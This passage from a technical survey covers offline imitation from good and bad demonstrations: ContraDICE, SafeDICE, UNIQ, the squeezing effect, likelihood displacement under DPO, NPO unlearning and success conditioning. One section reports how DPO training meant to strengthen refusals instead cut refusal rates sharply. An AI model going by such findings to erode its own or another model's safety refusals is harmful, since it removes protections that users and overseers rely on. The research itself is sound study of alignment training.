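ContraDICE, from Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, applies the same idea to recorded data. It uses small sets of good and bad demonstrations and a large unlabelled set, and minimises

KL(d ‖ d_good) − α · KL(d ‖ d_bad)

where α sets how much avoiding the bad data matters. Each KL term is convex in d. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest value. Subtracting one bowl from another can leave a hill with a valley on either side.

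This happens in the road example at α = 2 if the robot can divide its time in any way. The objective is −0.92 for a robot that is always on the road and 0.47 for one that is always on the verge, and both are local minima. An optimiser that starts with less than 20% of the time on the road goes downhill to the verge, the worse of the two.

Writing out the logarithms shows when the problem disappears:

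(1 − α) Σ d log d − Σ d (log d_good − α log d_bad)

The second sum is linear in d, and d log d is convex, so the objective is convex whenever α is at most 1, that is, whenever the bad data counts for no more than the good data. In the road example, the best policy spends 90% of its time on the road at α = 0, 98% at α = 0.5 and all of it at α = 1. Hoang and colleagues note that the argument depends on the KL divergence and can fail for related divergences, even with α below 1.

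The objective is convex in d but generally not in the policy, so ContraDICE optimises over d. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) explains this distinction for an earlier method, DemoDICE. The optimisation is subject to a flow constraint, which requires the time spent in a state to match how often episodes start there and how often the policy arrives from other states. A neural network learns the Lagrange multipliers for this constraint as a function Q(s, a).

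The densities themselves are unknown, so Hoang and colleagues pool the good and unlabelled data into one distribution, d_U, and rewrite the objective as

(1 − α) · KL(d ‖ d_U) − E_d[Ψ], where Ψ = log(d_good/d_U) − α log(d_bad/d_U)

One classifier compares the good data with the pool, and another does the same for the bad data. Their logits give Ψ, which acts as a reward for each step. In the detailed pseudocode, the classifiers take only the state that follows each action as input. The KL term keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. Its weight shrinks as α grows and reaches zero at α = 1, leaving ordinary offline reinforcement learning with Ψ as the reward.

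The exact training loss for Q contains an exponential, eˣ, that can become very large. Hoang and colleagues replace it with its linear lower bound, 1 + x. Clipping the exponential also prevented numerical failures but lowered performance.

The last step extracts a policy by cloning the pooled data, weighting each action by exp(Q(s, a)/β). A lower temperature β concentrates the weight on the best actions. Earlier methods used the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), in place of Q(s, a). In theory, both weightings lead to the same policy because V(s) is the same for every action in a state. Weighting by Q(s, a) was more stable in the experiments, which Hoang and colleagues attribute to its relying on one learned network instead of two.

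### What the bad demonstrations added

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets covering simulated walking robots, a robot hand and a kitchen. For the walking robots, they used one expert trajectory as the good data and ten trajectories from a random or partly trained policy as the bad data. The unlabelled set contained all the data from that weaker policy and 30 more expert trajectories. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to a reference expert:

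| Method | Labelled data used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the unlabelled data | None | 26.4 |
| Cloning the good data | Good | 2.9 |
| ReCOIL, an earlier matching method | Good | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE with α = 0 | Good | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |

The comparison between the two versions of ContraDICE is the most informative. The bad data added 15 points, but the gain varied widely between tasks. The score rose from 34.5 to 92.1 in one task where the hand moves an object, but only from 84.4 to 86.7 in one running task. SafeDICE's low score is less informative because it had no good demonstrations and most of the unlabelled data were poor.

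The test probably also overstates the benefit of using bad data. The bad examples came from the same source as most of the unlabelled set, so they showed the learner almost exactly what to ignore. Hoang and colleagues also chose α and β separately for each dataset. On one hopping dataset, the score was 7.9 at β = 10 and 94.4 at β = 30, although they report that β needs little tuning. Someone who couldn't try policies in the environment would have difficulty finding the right value.

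Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad trajectories were about as useful as one good one in these tasks. Good data can also make the method less necessary. With enough expert trajectories for the walking robots, a method called ILID could outperform the version of ContraDICE that uses no bad data. ILID discards recorded steps that don't connect to good behaviour, whereas ContraDICE may give some poor steps a high weight.

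### Why distance from bad data does not determine a policy

Without good demonstrations, the objective reduces to maximizing the policy's divergence from the bad ones. Suppose the bad demonstrators never entered a river beside the road. A policy that spends even 1% of its time in the river has an infinite KL divergence from the bad data, because the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator. Jang, Kim and colleagues reject this objective as unstable for that reason in *SafeDICE* (2023).

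The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, but maximising it still doesn't specify what the policy should do. Every policy that shares no state–action pair with the bad data reaches the maximum, whether the robot delivers parcels by a better route or drives in circles. SafeDICE and its successor UNIQ both use unlabelled data to specify the desired behaviour.

SafeDICE treats the unlabelled data as a mixture in which an unknown fraction α is bad. It subtracts that part and imitates the rest:

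d_target = (d_unlabelled − α · d_bad) / (1 − α)

If half the unlabelled data in the road example are bad, the robot is on the road 75% of the time in the mixture. Subtracting half the bad distribution and rescaling recovers the good demonstrators' 90%. Jang and colleagues estimate α as the largest fraction of the bad distribution that can be subtracted without making any probability negative. This works well if bad demonstrators do something that good ones almost never do. Here the good demonstrators also visit the verge, so the estimate is 0.625 instead of 0.5, and the target has the robot on the road 100% of the time. The mistake is harmless in this case, but SafeDICE imitates whatever is left after the subtraction, including any poor behaviour that the labelled examples didn't cover.

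*UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) instead maximises a distance from the undesirable demonstrations, plus a bonus for randomness. It learns a reward that is low on the undesirable data and a policy that earns a high reward. The reward and policy minimise the same loss, unlike the policy and classifier in GAIL, which are trained against each other. Undesirable demonstrations are scarce, so UNIQ estimates averages over them by reweighting unlabelled steps with the ratio d_bad/d_unlabelled, which it gets from classifiers. It then extracts the policy by weighted cloning of the unlabelled data, so the policy is mostly limited to behaviours in that data. When trained on undesirable data alone, the method gave inconsistent results and failed to learn a correct policy.

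They tested UNIQ on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The table shows average return, then average cost, for an unlabelled set of 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe trajectories. The last column is a policy trained only on safe demonstrations, which the other methods had to find for themselves:

| Task (cost limit) | SafeDICE | UNIQ | Safe data only |
|---|---|---|---|
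| Point-Goal (25) | 27.0, 46.8 | 23.4, 27.1 | 25.9, 26.0 |
| Car-Goal (25) | 33.5, 50.5 | 27.9, 31.0 | 26.2, 23.6 |
| Point-Button (25) | 28.8, 114.6 | 10.3, 19.1 | 16.4, 29.1 |
| Car-Button (50) | 21.4, 198.1 | 5.1, 65.8 | 4.4, 56.7 |

UNIQ had a much lower cost than SafeDICE on every task, and also a lower cost on data from the SafeDICE experiments. It still exceeded the cost limit on three of these four tasks. On Point-Button it met the limit but earned less reward than the policy trained on safe data, perhaps because it avoided useful actions that also appeared in unsafe episodes.

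In practice, UNIQ's results depend strongly on the quality of the unlabelled data, although Hoang and colleagues argue that in theory the reweighting removes this dependence. On Car-Button, UNIQ's cost was 35.9 when the unlabelled set had 1,600 safe trajectories and 144.0 when it had 100, with the same number of unsafe trajectories in both cases. This dependence is to be expected, because UNIQ's last step is to clone the unlabelled data.

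### Matching where to go, but not how often

Matching a good demonstrator's visitation distribution also copies that demonstrator's habits. A policy that matches a cautious driver will drive slowly, even where it could safely go faster. Seo and colleagues address this with DexDICE, which uses one set of safe but possibly slow demonstrations and another of fast but possibly unsafe ones. It minimises KL(d ‖ d_fast), but restricts the policy to state–action pairs that can occur under the safe demonstrator, however rarely they occur.

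A classifier estimates the boundary by comparing safe data with unlabelled data. On 38 simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations of each kind, DexDICE stayed within the cost limit on 31. A variant of DemoDICE that matched the safe demonstrator's distribution stayed within it on 32, but earned less reward on average in all three groups of tasks (0.27 against 0.37, 0.46 against 0.59, and 0.33 against 0.50). In a test with a real wheeled robot, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, taking 16.9 seconds on average. A policy cloned from the safe demonstrations succeeded eight times and took 36 seconds.

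Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an ideal policy that obeys the constraint has a high probability of never entering the unsafe region. The guarantee doesn't cover the policy they train, which samples actions from a Gaussian distribution and so always has some chance of choosing one outside the safe set.

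## Where probability goes when a bad trajectory is pushed down

When training takes probability from a bad response, other responses must gain it, and few losses specify which ones. The direct log p penalty, where p is the bad response's probability, lowers that response's logit by 1 − p and raises every other response's logit by its own probability. Each response's log-probability then changes by the change in its logit minus the probability-weighted average change across all logits.

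The table shows a very small step in the three-response case, at two points in training. The changes in probability are per unit of step size:

| | Good | Bad | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Push on logit | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Change in probability | +0.024 | −0.234 | +0.210 |
| Probability at a later point | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Push on logit | +0.2 | −0.99 | +0.79 |
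| Change in probability | −0.091 | −0.016 | +0.107 |

At the start, the unlabelled response is already the most likely, so it gains 90% of the probability that the bad one loses. At the later step, the good response's logit still rises, but by less than the average, so the good response loses more than five times as much probability as the bad one.

Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). When training keeps pushing down a response that is already unlikely, probability moves from most of the other responses to the one that is already most likely. In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren notes that such negative gradients occur in machine unlearning, DPO and some reinforcement learning, and that reversing the sign of the learning rate loses the convergence guarantees of ordinary gradient descent. Mouiche and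 Bahi reproduced the effect in logistic regression with 50 and 1,000 classes in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), so it doesn't require a deep network or language.

A real network can't adjust each logit separately. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, uses Ren and Sutherland's formula for how a step on a training example (x, y) changes predictions in another context x′:

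Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, so −G contains the pushes. A subtracts the average push. K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits at x also moves the logits at x′. In the table, K is the identity matrix, so each logit moves on its own. For a language model, x includes the tokens written so far, so a push on a token in the bad response can also move the logits of tokens in the good one.

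### How the preferred response can lose probability

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the preferred response during training meant to favour it. The DPO loss permits this. In the three-response case, the loss is 0.201 when the good, bad and third responses have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. It is also 0.201 when the probabilities are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.8, although the good response has then fallen below its starting probability of 0.2.

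The loss doesn't prevent the good response's probability from falling, but it can fall only if the good and bad responses share parameters or tokens. When the logits are independent, a DPO step pushes the good logit by +1, the bad logit by −1 and the unlabelled one by 0, all multiplied by DPO's weight, because the terms for all other responses' logits cancel. Each response's log-probability changes by the push on its own logit minus the probability-weighted average push. That average is p_good − p_bad, so the good response's log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − p_good + p_bad, which can't be negative. Training would then reach the loss of 0.201 with probabilities of about 0.40 for the good response, 0.13 for the bad one and 0.47 for the unlabelled one.

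Language models share nearly all their parameters between responses. The last layer computes a token's logit as the inner product of the token's vector and a hidden vector h, which summarises the text so far. DPO moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

Suppose each token's vector is a single number on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves h by −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards agreement:

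| | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Change in logit | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| New probability | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

"No" is now more than five times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the model's most likely answer is "Yes". Training also adjusts the tokens' vectors, which pushes the probability of "No" back up. Displacement therefore happens only if moving h has the larger effect.

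### Losing refusals by training on refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues found this behaviour in real models, as they describe in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They took prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-token answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs:

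| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The third row shows the largest fall, but the fall is harmless because the probability went to tokens with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement, and use "catastrophic" for cases where the probability goes to much worse responses. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, many training examples or the initial fine-tuning. In these experiments, training on one prompt with one-token answers was enough to cause it, and it also occurred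 with IPO and without the initial fine-tuning.

In their main experiment, they tried to train two assistants to refuse unsafe requests more often. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, the model wrote two responses and a judge model labelled them. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts. In the pairs of refusals, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred refusal along with that of the rejected one, although nothing in those pairs rewarded compliance.

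To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from their theory, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H⁺ is the sum of the hidden vectors along the preferred response and H⁻ the sum along the rejected one, the score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the preferred response. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the order of the scores matched the order of the falls exactly. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls.

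Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. Adding an ordinary likelihood term on the preferred response also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Filtering has to discard most of the data, because keeping more than about 15% of the pairs brought the problem back. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

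### Three losses compared token by token

Tuan and Wang analyse where probability goes by comparing the gradients of DPO, unlikelihood and ExMATE. Unlike DPO, unlikelihood and ExMATE include a likelihood term on the good response. Tuan and Wang consider steps where the good and bad responses have the same token separately from steps where their tokens differ, and they assume that the model's next-token distributions are nearly equal in the contexts of the two responses.

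The table applies their formulas with a penalty weight of 1 and a DPO weight of one half. In the first three rows, the good token has a probability of 0.2, the bad one 0.3 and all others together 0.5. The last two rows are for a token that both responses share:

| Push on logit | DPO | Unlikelihood | ExMATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good token | +0.50 | +0.89 | +0.86 |
| Bad token | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.51 |
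| All other tokens | 0 | −0.29 | −0.35 |
| Shared token, probability 0.2 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.64 |
| Shared token, probability 0.9 | 0 | −0.80 | +0.01 |

Where the tokens differ, all three losses raise the good token's logit and lower the bad token's. DPO doesn't change the other tokens' logits, and its gradient shrinks once the bad response is rare enough, even if the good one is still unlikely. The other two losses keep raising the good token's logit until its probability reaches 1, and at these values they lower every other logit. The exception is unlikelihood when the bad token's probability is above one half, for example at 0.9. The penalty then outweighs the likelihood term, and the logits of the remaining tokens rise along with the good token's.

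The shared tokens matter more for fluency. Unlikelihood pushes down any shared token whose probability is above one half, and these are often the words that hold a sentence together. Tuan and Wang give this as one reason unlikelihood training easily breaks a model's language. ExMATE's penalty is too weak to outweigh its likelihood term on shared tokens.

The zeros in DPO's gradient depend on the two contexts being identical, which they are only until the responses diverge. After that, the same token may have a probability of 0.8 in the good response and 0.5 in the bad one. If the two contexts share a logit for that token, DPO's push on the logit is proportional to 0.5 − 0.8, which is negative. DPO therefore lowers the logit of a shared token when the token is more likely in the good response, which also lowers the probability of the good response.

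The experiments mostly fit this analysis. In the CausalDialogue data, the good and bad examples have the same reply after different lines, so they share every reply token. DPO had an almost zero gradient there and learned nothing useful. Unlikelihood widened the gap between good and bad examples but predicted good replies less well than maximum likelihood, while ExMATE improved on both. On Anthropic's dialogue preferences, where the two replies differ, DPO produced the widest gap and much worse perplexity on preferred replies.

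Models with worse perplexity did not always give worse replies. GPT-4 preferred ExMATE to DPO alone by 47% to 40%, but it slightly preferred the usual recipe of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO to ExMATE alone, by 36% to 32%. ExMATE followed by DPO beat the usual recipe by 56% to 38%.

### Negative preference optimization

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. It is a severe test of pushing probability down, because there are often only bad examples to train on. The standard approach, gradient ascent, is the direct log p penalty. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) found that it soon leads to "catastrophic collapse", in which the model writes gibberish and loses its general abilities.

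The cause is that this penalty's push on the logit never fades, so every further step moves the model by about the same amount. Negative preference optimization (NPO) removes the preferred response from the DPO loss and keeps the rest:

(2/β) · log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

With β = 1, this is twice the penalty that trajectory classification puts on an undesirable episode. Its force on log π is

2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

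NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the response becomes rare relative to the reference. In the three-response case with β = 1, the weight is 0.06 once the bad response has fallen from 0.3 to 0.01. A full-strength step at that point would mostly hurt the good response. With β = 0.1 the weight is still 0.83 there, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. NPO shrinks the step but doesn't redirect it, so the probability the bad response loses still goes mainly to the most likely alternative.

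Zhang and colleagues proved that in a logistic-regression model, under certain conditions, the distance the parameters travel grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Both methods eventually diverge.

The experiments compared gradient ascent with negative preference optimization (NPO) on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. A Llama-2-7B chat model was first trained on all 200 and then trained to forget some. A statistical test compared this model with one that had never seen the authors to be forgotten, and a p-value above 0.05 counted as success. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. At 10%, only NPO combined with a retain loss, which is ordinary likelihood training on the data to be kept, succeeded while preserving most of the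 model's abilities. With tuned loss weights, this combination also succeeded at 50% and 90%.

Up to a point, a heavier retain loss improved forgetting as well as general ability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, as a model that never saw the author would. This supports the idea that a penalty works better when another part of the loss specifies what should replace the bad response. The p-value is a limited measure of forgetting, however. It measures whether two models behave alike on the benchmark, not whether someone could still extract the information with adversarial prompts. (For NPO on a model's own fresh failures, see "Training on the policy's own successes and failures".)

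### Keeping the preferred response likely

The simplest remedy for displacement adds a likelihood term, −log π(τ⁺), to the DPO loss. DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), adds a penalty only if the preferred response falls below its reference probability. It subtracts

λ · max(0, log [π_ref(τ⁺) / π(τ⁺)])

from the gap in log-ratio scores. In the three-response case with λ = 5 and β = 1, the loss stays at 0.20 for the policy that gives the good response a probability of 0.3, but rises to 0.66 for the one that gives it 0.15.

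Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, keep the combined probability of the two responses constant instead. Their method, N-DPO, adds the penalty

λ · ( log { [π(τ⁺) + π(τ⁻)] / [π_ref(τ⁺) + π_ref(τ⁻)] } )²

In practice they replace each π with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and average the token log-probabilities in the DPO loss too, because whole-response probabilities are tiny and depend heavily on length. If the penalty held the combined probability of the good and bad responses at exactly 0.5 in the three-response case, the unlabelled response would stay at 0.5 and the good response would gain all the probability the bad one lost.

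They trained three models on UltraFeedback with each method. The first number in each cell is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with GPT-4's, adjusted for length. The second is the average change, in percentage points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
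| DPO | 23.7, −2.80 | 21.7, −3.25 | 9.0, −1.58 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1, +3.88 | 4.1, +0.53 | 2.7, −4.89 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2, +0.81 | 15.9, +1.38 | 4.4, +1.28 |
| N-DPO | 25.5, −0.98 | 25.0, +3.04 | 9.9, +0.72 |

DPO-Positive protected the models' general abilities but cancelled the gain in win rate. The likelihood term did much worse on Llama, probably because it makes the model imitate the dataset's preferred answers, which may be worse than the model's own. In the refusal experiments, where the same kind of term helped, the preferred responses came from the model itself. N-DPO had the best win rate on all three models, though its designers ran the comparison.

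Im and colleagues also found that DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities in the Llama model by less than 2.5, but the token that fell furthest in a response typically fell by about 10. A response's probability can therefore fall sharply because of one or two tokens while the rest change much less. This helps explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred responses much less likely.

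### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Mouiche and Bahi reduce the push on a rejected response once it has become improbable. They multiply its log-ratio score by a gate

σ(50 · [m − 0.1])

where m is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at m = 0.2, 0.5 at m = 0.1 and 0.08 at m = 0.05. A second version uses the token probability at the tenth percentile and a lower threshold. The gate also slows the growth of the gap between the two scores, so DPO's weight stays high for longer and keeps raising the preferred response.

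They tested the gate on Pythia-410M with Anthropic's dialogue preferences. The table gives changes in log-probability, together with those for IPO and for Cal-DPO, a 2024 method that pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets:

| Method | Gap | Preferred response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
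| Gate on mean probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate on tenth percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Under DPO, the preferred, rejected and unrelated responses all became less likely, while the log-probability of the model's own top choice rose by 5.85, as expected from the squeezing effect. The gate reversed the fall in the preferred response's log-probability, but Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate. The size of this fall also varies a lot between models, and on the same data it was only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B under DPO. The evidence that the gate improves answers is thin, since GPT judges preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons on just 30 prompts.

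Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. An f-divergence averages a function f(t) over the reference policy's responses, where t = π/π_ref. KL uses f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at t = 1. This does no harm when the penalty covers all possible responses, because their probabilities must add up to 1 and can't all fall. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimum under this narrower penalty gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability.

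They therefore propose choosing an f whose minimum is at t = 1 or above. Their example, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which isn't convex. SquaredPO replaces each log-ratio score s in the DPO loss with s/t, so the score gets more weight as the response becomes less likely.

This condition is necessary but, as they acknowledge, not proven sufficient, and the three-response case shows why. With β = 1, the SquaredPO loss is 0.03 for the policy that gives the good response a probability of 0.3, but only 0.00003 for the one that gives it 0.15, because the bad response's scaled score is so negative. The protection must therefore come from how training proceeds. The loss becomes small after a modest fall in the bad response's probability, so further reductions can lower it only slightly.

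Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and SquaredPO, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with the starting model's. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one epoch (one pass through the data), 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's win rates were 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0%. SquaredPO avoided the decline but hardly improved on the starting model, although the researchers had not tuned its settings. It still made the preferred summaries less likely, but by less than DPO did. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

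### Using the closest pairs differently

Filtering out pairs with similar responses may discard useful training data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents MixDPO, which trains on pairs in order from the widest rating gap to the narrowest. It uses DPO until the gap falls below 0.5, then switches to imitating the preferred response. About 7,400 of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs fall below this threshold.

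On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 14.4%, against 9.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a model as judge, MixDPO scored lower than DPO, 16.6% against 20.4%. Raising the threshold to 1 cut MixDPO's AlpacaEval score to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 cut it to 3.8%, both below DPO's score. Imitation seems to help as a short final stage, but not when it replaces much of the preference training.

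*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ComPO, which replaces the preference loss on close pairs, defined as pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference policy. ComPO makes many small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It then combines the results into an update that changes only about 1% of that layer's weights.

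Mistral-7B-Instruct had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of 24.1% with DPO alone. Using DPO on the clearer pairs and then ComPO on 100 close pairs raised the score to an average of 25.9% over five runs, with a best of 27.1%. In the examples that Chen and colleagues checked, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses moved slightly in the intended direction or stayed the same. In one example, the preferred response rose from −46.76 to −46.73 and the rejected one fell from −47.41 to −47.52.

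### Disagreement about the cause

These remedies assume different causes of displacement, and two of the proposed causes involve nearly opposite kinds of pairs. Razin and colleagues blame pairs whose responses are too similar, and Pang and colleagues likewise found that DPO worked worst on pairs with close ratings. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, blames "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already unlikely under the model. DPO gives such pairs a small weight, but the paper argues that it is not small enough to contain a large, noisy gradient from the rejected response. The gate is based on a similar view.

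The one-token experiments are evidence against squeezing as the only cause, since a DPO step on independent logits can't lower the preferred token's probability. Squeezing is more plausible in long responses. After the two responses diverge, the rejected one continues through contexts that the preferred one never reaches, so nothing offsets the penalty there. The most likely tokens in those contexts gain probability, and shared parameters can carry this change over to the preferred response.

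Im and colleagues attribute displacement to the constant that cancels out of the DPO loss, because without it the loss doesn't depend on the probability of responses outside the pair. Pipano and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the KL penalty. Both accounts explain why the loss permits displacement, but neither predicts which pairs will show it. With the same loss and penalty, DPO made preferred responses more likely when their CHES scores were low, and also for LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback.

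Similarity and low probability may both matter, since a rejected response can resemble the preferred one and still contain a few very unlikely tokens. The filtering and gating experiments used different models and data, so they can't separate the two causes. A direct test would group one set of pairs by both similarity and the rejected response's starting probability, then train on each group separately.

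## What failures add to imitating successes

Penalising bad trajectories can also lower the probability of good ones, so a developer needs a reason to train on failures. The simple alternative is success conditioning, which means imitating only the trajectories that succeeded. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) lists several methods that do this under other names, including rejection sampling for chatbots and STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions. In Gong and colleagues' safe-control tests, training on both desirable and undesirable episodes worked better than training on desirable ones alone, but that result doesn't explain where the gain comes from or when to expect it.

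### The policy that imitation aims for

Let Q(s, a) be the policy's chance of success after taking action a in state s, and V(s) its average chance of success from s. By Bayes' rule, the policy that chooses actions as they appear in successful trajectories is

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, imitating the successes gives exactly this policy. Suppose a policy chooses evenly between two actions that succeed 80% and 20% of the time, so its overall success rate is 50%. Success conditioning raises the probability of choosing the better action to 80% and the overall success rate to 68%.

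Russo proved that π⁺ also solves a trust-region problem, which means finding the largest improvement available within a set distance of the old policy. The improvement is a first-order estimate, which scores the new actions by their success rates under the old policy. The distance is the χ² divergence:

χ²(π⁺ ‖ π) = Σ π(a | s) · [π⁺(a | s)/π(a | s) − 1]²

The size of the region equals the variance of the success rates across the policy's own actions, divided by V², so nobody chooses it. By Russo's identity, this number equals both the distance moved and the relative improvement in every state. In the example, the success rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the relative improvement is (0.3/0.5)², or 36%, which raises the mean to 0.68. In tasks with several steps, the true improvement is at least this large.

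The identity also shows how success conditioning fails. The exact update never makes the policy worse, but it may hardly change it. In Russo's example, two arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the policy pulls each equally often. One update raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, a relative improvement of (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so the update closes 1% of the gap. A developer can detect such a small change without running new trials, because the distance between the old and new policies depends only on their probabilities.

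This guarantee holds only if "success" means what the developer cares about. When outcomes have graded scores, people often imitate only the trajectories that score above some threshold. Russo simulated 100 arms, of which 99 had an average reward of 0.5 with results mostly near 0 or 1, and one reliably gave a reward of about 0.9. Raising the threshold helped at first, because the reliable arm nearly always passed. At very high thresholds, the volatile arms passed more often than the reliable one, so imitating the successes lowered the average reward.

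### Repeating the update

Developers usually run several rounds of training, each on new trajectories from the latest policy. Russo left open where repeated rounds lead. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that under mild conditions the policy's value converges to the best achievable using only actions that the starting policy sometimes took. Earlier work on reward-weighted regression, which has the same update, had already proved convergence in the limit, and Brun and Sun added explicit bounds on the number of rounds.

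In a one-step task, after k rounds of imitating successes, each action's probability is proportional to its starting probability times Q^k, where Q is the action's success rate. If two actions have success rates of 80% and 20%, the odds on the better one quadruple every round, and four rounds raise its probability from 0.5 to above 0.99. With Russo's two arms, the odds grow by only 2% a round, so the same increase takes 230 rounds.

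Brun and Sun's bound for getting within ε of the best success rate grows only with log(1/ε) in one-step tasks. Its constant, however, grows without limit as the second-best action approaches the best. For longer tasks with discounted rewards, the bound is proportional to 1/εᵖ, where p is at least 1 and can be very large. Both bounds are worst-case and assume exact updates. With a finite sample, a good but rare action may never appear among the successes, and Russo warns that progress could stall because the method doesn't force exploration.

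### Adding a contrast with failures

Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, worked out when a contrast between successes and failures improves on success conditioning. Their loss is

average of max(0, δ + log π(a⁻ | s) − log π(a⁺ | s)) − λ · average of log π(a⁺ | s)

Here a⁺ is an action from a successful trajectory and a⁻ an action from a failed one in the same state. The first term is a hinge that penalizes a gap of less than δ between their log-probabilities. The second term, weighted by λ, trains the policy to imitate the successes. This "plain hinge" is the type of loss used in SLiC-HF. The "reference hinge" replaces each log-probability inside the maximum with a log-ratio score, so the penalty depends on the gap in how much the two probabilities have changed.

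When outcomes are partly luck, some pairs point the wrong way. With success rates of 80% and 20%, the better action sometimes fails and the worse one sometimes succeeds, though pairs that favour the better action are 16 times as common. The table applies Sarangi and Sinha's formulas to a policy that already takes the better action 90% of the time:

| Policy | Probability of better action | Success rate |
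|---|---|---|
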